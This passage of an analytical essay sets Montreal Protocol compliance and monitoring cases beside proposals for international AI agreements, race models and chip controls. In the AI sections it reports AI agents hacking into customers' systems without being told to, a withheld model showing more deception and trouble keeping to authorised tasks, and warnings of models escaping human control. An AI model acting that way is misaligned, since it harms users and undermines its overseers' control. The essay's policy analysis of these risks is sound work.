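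The parties can respond to a country's noncompliance by offering help, issuing a caution, or suspending its rights under the treaty. Lundberg and colleagues note that the emphasis is on help and that suspension is for extreme cases. A suspended country could lose its right to trade in the chemicals with other parties, so the trade ban on countries outside the treaty could also punish members that break its rules.

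Russia tested the procedure in the 1990s. Like other industrialised countries, it had to stop making and using CFCs by 1996, but its economy had collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union. In 1995 it told the parties that it would miss the deadline and asked for more time. Over Russia's objections, the parties limited its exports of the chemicals to certain former Soviet states, and they linked international help to better reporting and a plan for phasing out production.

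Russia was not an Article 5 country, so it could not use the Multilateral Fund. The Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, paid for much of the conversion, and a group of donor governments helped pay to close the factories. Russia stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late. Paying a country that has broken its limits may tempt others to break theirs. But Russia admitted the problem in advance and accepted restrictions on its exports, so a country that could afford to comply on time would have been worse off following its example.

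Smaller breaches bring a milder response. South Korea reported exporting 37 tonnes of HCFCs in 2008 and 18.2 tonnes in 2009 to a country that had not accepted the Copenhagen Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat records that the parties found South Korea in non-compliance with the trade rules but took no further action, because South Korea had promised not to authorise more such exports.

Both cases came to light because the countries themselves supplied the information. Many countries were slow to report their data in the 1990s. By August 1997, 113 countries had reported their 1995 data and 38 still had not, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixteenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group*.

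Lundberg and colleagues nevertheless find that, for most of the phase-out, countries' reported use was on average below the treaty's limits, and that developing countries started cutting before they had to. After signing a new regional trade agreement, countries tended to use more of several of the chemicals but still stayed within their limits. For example, a country with a limit of 100 tonnes might go from using 60 to using 70. Clauses on ozone in the trade agreements offset this increase, and it made no clear difference whether a trading partner could enforce them through a formal dispute. Complying was therefore probably not much of a sacrifice for most governments by that stage.

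### Why a threat needs detection

Barrett argues that a threat strong enough to keep countries in a treaty will also stop them from cheating, but this holds only if the others notice the cheating. In the earlier example of ten countries with a trade ban, once nine have joined, the tenth gets 6 units by joining and cutting CFCs, and 0 by staying out. If it joins but secretly makes no cuts, it gets 9, because it benefits from the others' cuts and keeps its trade.

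If the other members treated a country they caught cheating as an outsider, the average payoff from cheating would be 9(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being caught. This is more than the payoff of 6 from complying if *p* is below one third. The protocol's usual response is gentler. If a country that is caught only has to start complying, its payoff is 6 when caught and 9 when not, so in this model cheating has a higher average payoff than complying unless the country is certain to be caught.

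Most governments probably do not face temptations like these. Once factories have switched to good substitutes, going back to CFCs saves a country very little, and a government that is caught loses some of its standing with other governments. A single company may still be tempted, because it keeps the whole saving and is hardly affected by the damage to its country's reputation.

### The CFC-11 from eastern China

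CFC-11 was once commonly used to make plastic foam expand. All parties were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from a few exempted uses, and they reported almost no production. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking it, so scientists expected emissions to continue but gradually fall.

Scientists can work out how much of a gas is being released without visiting any factories. Suppose the air contains 5,000 units of the gas and 2% of it breaks down each year. With no emissions, the total would fall by 100 units in a year. If it falls by only 50, somebody must have released 50.

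Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues did this calculation for CFC-11 in a 2018 *Nature* paper. They found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Emissions had risen to about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above their 2002 to 2012 average. Faster leaks from old equipment could not easily explain the rise, and some of the measurements suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

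In the same year EIA, an environmental campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, to make foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source of the emissions. They measured polluted air at stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, and used weather models to work out where it had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise.

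Most of the CFC-11 used in foam stays inside it for years, so the factories must have made far more than they released. The treaty's technical panel estimated from the rise in emissions that new production worldwide was 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. The Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories, but others still started up.

China's government inspected more than a thousand foam companies, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring. Measurements published in 2021 showed that emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, below their level before the rise. Worldwide emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to the average for 2008 to 2012.

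The parties did not formally find China in breach, and nobody cut off its trade. Publicity followed by action within China seems to have stopped most of the production. The threat of suspension may have contributed, but the national government also had little to gain from a few companies saving money on foam. Detection was enough because the government could close the factories and wanted to. The treaty would have been much harder to enforce against a government that was itself behind the cheating.

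### HFC-23 and the missing stations

The gap between reported and measured emissions has lasted longer for HFC-23, a greenhouse gas that factories produce while making HCFC-22. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues estimated that the world had released 15,900 tonnes of it in 2018, more than in any earlier year. China and India had reported destroying nearly all of their HFC-23 by then. If they had, emissions should have fallen by almost nine tenths between 2014 and 2017.

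Factories may have destroyed less HFC-23 than they reported, some producers may not have reported at all, or other processes may have made HFC-23 that nobody counted. These explanations call for different remedies. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the gap remained when the parties met in November 2026.

More monitoring stations would help locate the sources of emissions. The stations on Jeju and Hateruma happened to be downwind of the foam factories in eastern China, but large parts of the world have no station close enough to trace emissions this way. This is partly why scientists have still not located the sources of all of the rise in CFC-11 emissions after 2012.

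At the same meeting, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the Global South, and who would run them, pay for them, share the data and be liable. The Secretariat says the parties recognised the importance of these questions but could not agree on arrangements for host countries, and took no decision. They also could not agree on better licensing, reporting and measures against illegal trade, even as optional tools.

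Trade bans and payments give governments strong reasons to join and to make cuts that others can see. They do much less about a factory that no government has reported, and the parties may not know it exists unless a monitoring station is close enough to detect its emissions. Hosting a station is a public good, since every party benefits from the data, but the host has to provide the site and may expose violations by its own companies.

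## Would leading AI states and companies gain from restraint?

Two of the explanations for the Montreal Protocol's success rest on self-interest. Cutting CFCs benefited the United States even if no other country cut them, and DuPont could hope to sell substitutes. The same reasoning would favour an AI agreement if the United States, China or a large developer stood to gain by holding back its most capable systems.

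### Harms that a country can reduce by itself

Some harms from AI fall mainly on the country where companies use it. *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by KSL, says that two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed that their AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) hacked into customers' systems without being told to. A rule that makes such break-ins rarer helps Americans whatever China does.

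Some American states have passed rules of this kind without waiting for a treaty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. The trade news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like the 1978 spray-can bans, these laws are cheap, but they are less strict, since they mostly require disclosure and leave companies free to build what they like.

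National rules offer less protection against a catastrophe that would cross borders. Many researchers fear that developers could lose control of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Suppose the United States and China each run a project with a 10% chance of a disaster that would ruin both. The combined risk is 19%. If one country stops, the risk falls to 10%, but it rises to 20% if the other then cuts corners and doubles its own risk. If the United States had acted alone on CFCs, most of the problem would still have been in place by 2100, but the delay would have been worth a great deal to Americans. A delay in AI could be valuable too, if researchers used the time to make the systems safer.

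### The four payoffs

A country that gave up CFCs alone might have lost some export sales, but it did not risk being dominated by a rival that kept using them. AI can strengthen a country's economy and armed forces relative to others, so a country that holds back alone may suffer a loss that has no counterpart in the EPA's estimates for ozone.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | Lowest risk of catastrophe, and neither gains a decisive lead | China may gain a decisive lead, and Americans still face the risk from Chinese systems |
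| **United States races** | The United States may gain a decisive lead, and everyone faces the risk from American systems | Either may win, and the risk of catastrophe is highest |

People disagree about how much a lead is worth, how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) put numbers on these judgements in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, a state that builds superintelligence first and keeps control of it gets a payoff of 1. In the harshest version, the other state gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, both lose *C*. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused to make its system safe. Two equally capable states each have an even chance of winning if they act alike, but one that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time.

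Their formulas give these average payoffs to each of two equal states:

| What the state and its rival do | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.78 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.29 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.38 |

If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1), the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is four times as bad (*C* = 4), they are in a two-player tipping game, where each wants to do what the other does. If it is 12 times as bad (*C* = 12), each state gains by pausing even if its rival races, which is the position Sunstein thought the United States was in over ozone.

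The step from the second game to the third is large because pausing alone achieves so little. If its rival races, a state that also races has a 42.5% chance of a safe win. Pausing cuts that chance to about 18% but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably finish first. Giving up 24 percentage points of the first to avoid 2.7 points of the second makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9. Pausing is much easier to justify when the rival also pauses. Racing would then add 19 points to the chance of a safe win but 12 points to the risk of catastrophe, so pausing is better if *C* is above about 1.6.

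Between those two values, a state should pause only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The minimum confidence is 79% at *C* = 2 and 31% at *C* = 4.

Someone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction may set *C* far above 12, in which case a state gains from restraint even if it acts alone. But the model may overstate the benefits of restraint. It assumes that a state that pauses still builds superintelligence later, without any risk, and that the loser never builds its own. If the loser carried on, it could still cause the catastrophe that the winner had tried to avoid.

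### What a lead changes

President Donald Trump says the United States is leading China "by a lot". In the model, a state with a large lead loses less by pausing. If it has a 90% chance of winning when both states race or both pause, it still wins about two thirds of the time when it pauses and its rival races. The leader gains by pausing alone once *C* is above about 1. The weaker state has less reason to pause, and would use the leader's pause to catch up unless *C* is above 3.7.

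A lasting ban is less attractive to a leader than a pause, because the leader gives up a race it expected to win. If a ban left each side with 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, the state with a 90% chance of winning would prefer the ban to a race only if *C* were above about 1.8. Its rival would always prefer the ban. A freeze that preserved some of the lead would suit the leader better and its rival less well.

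An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), helps explain why a narrow lead is dangerous. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams.

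When everyone knows every team's skill, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity, *e*. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. The second team could then catch up only by dropping its own safety to zero, which guarantees disaster, so it does not try. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would have a reason to overtake. The leader therefore accepts a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which lowers the risk to 40%.

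With full enmity, and skill varying over the same range as safety, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill run a 50% risk. Five such teams run an 80% risk. If two teams know each other's skill, the risk is 67%. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts, but the direction of the effects matters. Adding teams raises the risk, and sharing information about progress can also raise it unless the two sides agree to slow down.

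### Is losing the race worse than running it?

Those who want the United States to race think the worst of the four outcomes would be for it to hold back while its rival does not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. That year Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a moratorium by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and cited the Chinese company Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion. On this view, a catastrophe is uncertain, but an authoritarian rival with overwhelming force would itself be a disaster.

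Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and argue that this makes racing to build it self-defeating. If one country's project could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to overpower any army could also overpower the state that built it. Only very fast progress could produce such a lead, which would leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it against their country's democracy.

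Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a "trust dilemma". In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman are assuming that winning is worth very little, which Aschenbrenner would deny.

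Another of their examples shows how a state that takes the danger seriously could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10% would reverse that decision. The fear of falling behind is therefore a strong reason against unilateral restraint, but a much weaker one against a mutual limit that each side could verify.

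The argument also weakens if AI increases a country's power gradually. A rival would then have less reason to start a war, but a country would give up growth and military strength each year it held back. Katzke and Futerman themselves think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a limit on superintelligence alone.

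### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to the wire report *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". Two weeks later he hosted Chinese president Xi Jinping in Washington. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs.

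As the summit ended, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). The same article reports his remark about leading by a lot. He compared fears that AI would kill everyone to global warming, which he called a hoax. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said. In a November interview, he said he could accept some safeguards as long as they did not leave the country far behind its Chinese rivals, according to the Reuters report *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

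Trump's position is consistent with the model if he thinks the risk of catastrophe is close to zero, because racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Much therefore depends on whose risk estimates he believes. Trust in estimates also mattered in 1987, when the American case for cutting CFCs rested on projections. The American public is more worried about AI than Trump is. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that KSL cites, 55% said it would be good to slow AI development.

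China's official language is more alarmed. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay under the name Qing Yuan, 青原 (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). It warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might come to threaten human survival, and says no country can manage such risks alone. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

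But the *Qiushi* essay doesn't propose a pause. It calls on countries to leave industry room to experiment, attacks unilateral export controls, and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. A country that is behind in AI has reason to favour shared technology and limits on the leader whether or not it fears a catastrophe. The essay is therefore better evidence that Beijing would discuss a limit than that it would accept one. According to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), the US and China each see the other as the problem.

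### Does any developer stand where DuPont stood?

Anthropic earns almost all its revenue from its AI models, while DuPont earned only 2% of its revenue from CFCs. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Google is closer to DuPont because it earns most of its money from advertising, but a company also needs something to gain from a limit.

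One possible substitute is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would form theories about the world and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals of its own and take no actions. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

Scientist AI is commercially weak as a replacement for agents. A company that pays an agent to write and test software wants the work done, and a system that only estimates whether a change will cause a fault leaves most of that work to people. Bengio also suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the estimated chance of harm is too high. It would then sell best under a rule requiring guardrails, while a ban on agents would destroy that market. Inspectors would also have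 trouble distinguishing agents from non-agents. They can test whether a refrigerant contains chlorine, but a user could turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers.

Narrow systems are another candidate. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. Katzke and Futerman think it plausible that several such systems, each better than people at one task, could together bring economic benefits similar to those of a general one. A limit on general models would enlarge the market for narrow systems, and Google, which makes both kinds, might lose less than Anthropic or OpenAI. A refrigerator maker had to replace one gas with another, but a customer giving up a general model might need a dozen specialised ones, and nobody has built one for many tasks.

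Large developers could more easily profit from safety rules with high fixed costs. If testing a model costs $100 million a year, that would be about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate, but 17% of the revenue of a competitor that brings in $600 million. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026) urges readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become cover for entrenching American developers. Cato made a similar complaint about DuPont. The two cases are only partly alike, because DuPont eventually stopped making CFCs, while a testing rule lets the big AI developers keep making the product that worries people.

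A freeze on new models could also raise profits for a time, since developers would save the cost of building the next one. Take an invented company that sells $60 billion of AI services a year, pays $35 billion to run its models and spends $20 billion on developing better ones:

| Situation | Sales | Running costs | Development | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps developing | 60 | 35 | 20 | 5 |
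| It alone stops, and loses 90% of its business | 6 | 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Everyone stops, and prices hold | 60 | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| Everyone stops, but weaker rivals catch up and prices halve | 30 | 35 | 0 | −5 |

Like DuPont, this company would resist stopping alone but might welcome a global freeze. It would gain only if the freeze also held back companies that are behind, because otherwise they could catch up and erase its advantage.

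Investors are counting on far more than today's sales. KSL reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, and according to Fortune it had promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. Even with a profit of $25 billion a year, a company would take 80 years to earn $2 trillion. A freeze would be much harder on a developer that has committed to buying vast amounts of computing power than it was on DuPont, which had spare CFC plants and little growth to give up.

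Amodei's appeal for the whole industry to slow down resembles DuPont's 1986 call for worldwide limits. But DuPont was responding partly to the threat of strict regulation, and AI companies face much less pressure from Washington. A June 2026 executive order only asks them to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said the country does not need a moratorium.

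### When OpenAI held back a model

A company may still restrain itself when a product is bad for business. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

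OpenAI delayed releasing the model even though no law required it to and the delay let rivals take some of its sales. This is evidence of restraint without a treaty. But customers will not want a more deceptive agent after one has already broken into their systems, so OpenAI itself would have borne much of the harm from releasing the model. In this respect, its decision is more like Johnson Wax dropping CFCs from its spray cans than a CFC producer leaving the market.

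It also delayed a release without stopping development. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Other developers may slow down too if their customers make the same complaints, but they have less reason to hold back a model that works well for customers and adds slightly to a risk everyone shares.

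## Could an AI agreement use trade bans, payments and adjustable limits?

If the leading states and developers gain too little from holding back, an agreement has to change their payoffs. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with non-members and paying poorer members, and its adjustable limits let governments start with cuts they were ready to accept. Several writers have drafted AI agreements since 2023, some of which use similar tools.

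### What the drafts would do to outsiders

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as international bodies check whether countries meet aviation safety standards. A country would pass if it had put the common standards into law and could enforce them. The standards might, for example, require its regulator to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Members would refuse goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting AI chips and models to those countries. The plan leaves out military AI.

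*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone. The draft agreement bans training above 10²⁴ operations, with a few exceptions, and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve any training run above 10²². About 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to an estimate cited in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), so the ban starts at less than a tenth of what each of them used.

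| | Montreal Protocol | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports to outsiders | Members ban the chemicals | Members can withhold chips and models | Members refuse chips and chipmaking equipment by default |
| Imports from outsiders | Members ban the chemicals and listed products | Members ban goods that use uncertified AI | Members can restrict trade with a state trying to build superintelligence |
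| Last resort | Trade bans | Loss of market access | Cyber or military attack on the project |

Both drafts deal with the temptation to leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a country should have to write the trade restrictions into its own law to stay certified. Governments could then stop enforcing the rules only by acting together. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement would be harder to launch and might unravel if a key market left. In MIRI's draft, every member must refuse to sell chips to outsiders but need only "assist, or not impede" the harsher measures, so a government could leave sanctions to the United States and China.

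*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists several draft treaties and notes that some writers expect a deal between two states to be easier at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", a non-proliferation treaty for the most advanced AI chips. In June 2026 the campaigner Andrea Miotti renewed the call for a ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*.

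### Chips are easier to withhold than CFCs

The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting chemicals when the ozone hole first caused concern. But CFCs were an old technology, and countries such as South Korea could expand production. Advanced chips are much harder to make. Scher and colleagues point out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialized memory they use. If these companies' home governments belonged to an agreement, a country outside it would have few other places to buy chips.

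The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling the equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. To see why, suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips, and a fifth of those still in use go out of use each year. If it can't replace them, it has about 33,000 left after five years. If it also has a factory making 20,000 a year, it keeps all 100,000 for as long as the factory runs.

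Taiwan needs a special arrangement because many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections, under which it accepts the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party.

China is a bigger difficulty because its growing chip industry could let it hold out against a chip ban for longer than almost any other country. A ban would hurt most in countries that could not build the most advanced models anyway. It could therefore help turn a US-Chinese agreement into a global one, but it probably could not get the US and China to agree.

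### Today's controls punish rivals, whatever they do

The United States already restricts exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries. China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps.

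Neither set of controls rewards a country for limiting its AI. Suppose that access to advanced chips is worth 8 units to a country, and that holding back its own AI would cost it 5. If the supplier regards this country as a rival, its payoffs depend on the supplier's rule:

| | Supplier sells to any country that holds back | Supplier sells only to friends |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 3 | −5 |
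| It does not | 0 | 0 |

If a country can buy chips only by accepting limits on its AI programme, it gains by restraining itself. If it is denied chips either way, it keeps its programme and tries to make its own chips. The Montreal trade bans worked the first way, and even exempted non-parties that could prove they complied. The United States could offer to lift its controls for any country that accepts verified limits, but it would then lose a tool for keeping China behind. China would face the same choice over its own technology.

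### Would members carry out a chip ban?

Fear of leakage helped make the Montreal trade ban credible, and a similar motive could exist for AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

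Suppose that selling chips to an outsider would earn the members $20 billion a year, and that a disaster there would cost them $100 trillion. A ban would benefit the group if it lowered the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. But one supplier country might earn the whole $20 billion while bearing only 1% of the damage. That country would want to sell unless its sales raised the yearly chance by more than 2 percentage points. An agreement therefore must require each supplier to enforce the ban, as both drafts do for at least some exports.

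Governments also have to believe in the danger. If they think the chance of disaster is near zero, they will see a trade ban only as lost business. The United States showed it was willing to relax a ban on its main rival for money in December 2025, when President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

Companies would be divided. Developers subject to AI limits would want protection from unrestricted competitors, as CFC users in member countries did, but chipmakers would lose customers.

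### Leakage that customs officers cannot stop

The three categories in the Montreal trade rules have rough equivalents in AI:

| Montreal category | AI counterpart | Can the authorities find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chemicals | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Usually, since they are physical goods from a few suppliers |
| Products containing the chemicals | Models, and online services that give access to them | Often, if a company sells them openly |
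| Products made with the chemicals | Anything people design, write or manage with a model's help | Rarely |

The parties gave up on restricting trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, because inspectors cannot tell from a finished circuit board whether the factory cleaned it with CFCs. They also could not tell from a car which AI model helped design it, and AI can contribute to almost any product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls would have to keep developing to deal with it.

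If members certify countries, they don't have to test each product, but they do have to decide how much of an uncertified country's trade to block. Suppose such a country sells members $2 billion of AI services a year and $98 billion of everything else. If members block only the AI services, the country's other exporters can still use the same models. Blocking everything would cover 50 times as much trade, and members might well refuse to do it. The country can also evade the rule by sending its models' output through a company in a certified country.

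Leakage is a worse problem for AI because models can be copied. A smuggled tonne of CFC-11 does a tonne's worth of damage, but anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on any number of suitable computers. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models by mid-2025 that had used more computation in training than their draft's limit, and the developers of many of them have probably published the weights. The draft would not recall those models. It would only stop people from training them much further, by setting a lower limit, 10²³ operations, on further training.

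Outsiders can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official says Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

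How much distillation would matter depends on the agreement. Under the licensing plan, members could keep building stronger models, and outsiders could keep distilling them. If members stopped at a fixed limit, outsiders could use distillation to catch up with the members' best models, but it would help much less in surpassing them.

MIRI's draft would still let outsiders rent members' chips over the internet, although inspectors would check what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues say members could ban these rentals and outside access to their models. Such a ban would make distillation harder, but members would lose more sales.

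### Paying countries to give up a capability

Most of the rewards in these proposals are forms of access to technology. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology and spread its benefits. The body could also inspect companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff, so that poor countries could join cheaply. Scher and colleagues suggest offering security and the use of AI infrastructure. Under their draft, the right to buy and run AI chips under supervision would also be a reward for joining. The United States and China would initially pay for the inspecting body.

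The Multilateral Fund paid companies' extra costs of making the same refrigerators without CFCs. A country that gives up training an advanced model may have no equipment to replace, and it saves the cost of training, but it loses whatever benefits the model might have brought.

Take an invented country that planned to spend $10 billion on a model with a one-in-five chance of earning $100 billion and a four-in-five chance of earning nothing. It could make very different claims:

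| What the country counts as its cost | Claim ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Equipment it has to replace | 0 |
| Average profit it gives up | 10 |
| Profit if the model would have succeeded | 90 |
| Military strength it might have gained | No agreed price |

An auditor can check what a new foam machine costs, but not whether an unbuilt AI model would have worked or whether a country ever meant to build it. If payments depended on plans, governments would have reason to announce ambitious ones. The credits for destroying HFC-23 created a similar problem.

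These payments would also have to continue, unlike those for CFCs, because a country can restart an AI programme whenever it has the chips and staff. Continuing access would therefore work better than a grant, because the supplier can end it if the country breaks the agreement.

Access can also spread the danger that the agreement is meant to limit. The chips that run a permitted model can also train a forbidden one, whereas equipment for making HFC-134a does not help anyone make CFC-11. Engineers who learn to operate advanced AI systems also learn something about building them. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn technological secrets, and warn that countries with weaker AI industries might do the same.

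Renting out computing power is therefore safer than supplying chips. A country that leaves the agreement keeps any chips it has received, but immediately loses access to computing power rented from a supervised data centre in a member country. Renting out finished models is safer still, although customers could use the models' answers to train models of their own.

Another government can switch off a recipient's rented access. The Stimson Center notes that India worried about depending on richer countries for CFC substitutes, while those countries worried about protecting their patents. With AI, the dependence could extend to hospitals, schools and government offices. A country that feared losing access in an unrelated quarrel might prefer to develop its own models. Payments in money would avoid this dependence, but it would be hard to decide how much to pay.

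### Expert panels without a limit to adjust

The Stimson Center describes the experts on the ozone panels as independent advisers who set out options but did not recommend policy. The technology panel needed people from industry because academic journals had not yet covered the newest substitutes.

AI now has two bodies of this kind. About 30 governments, the European Union and the United Nations backed the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Two shorter updates came out in between because the subject was changing too fast for a yearly report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI. The panel is due to report every year to a meeting of governments, but it will not prescribe policies.

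These reports can help governments agree on the facts, which mattered a great deal for ozone. But they don't lead to a vote on an AI limit, because no international limit exists. Unlike the ozone technology panel, the experts also don't have a large group of companies trying to meet the same target and comparing results. The companies that compete to sell the newest AI models hold much of the knowledge about them.

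The European Union's AI Act has an adjustable threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the figure to keep up with technology, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six.

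This resembles a Montreal adjustment, because the new figure applies in all 27 countries without a vote in each national parliament. It also applies to American and Chinese developers who sell in Europe. But the EU already had common courts and institutions when it passed the law, and developers who cross the threshold only take on extra duties. Governments would be much warier of a procedure that could stop their companies from building a model.

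### Why a four-year review is too slow

A tonne of CFC-11 destroyed as much ozone in 1996 as in 1987. The same amount of computing produces a stronger AI model each year, as researchers find better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a fixed limit would loosen by itself:

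| Time since the limit was set | What training at 10²⁴ operations achieves, in operations at the original efficiency |
|---|---|
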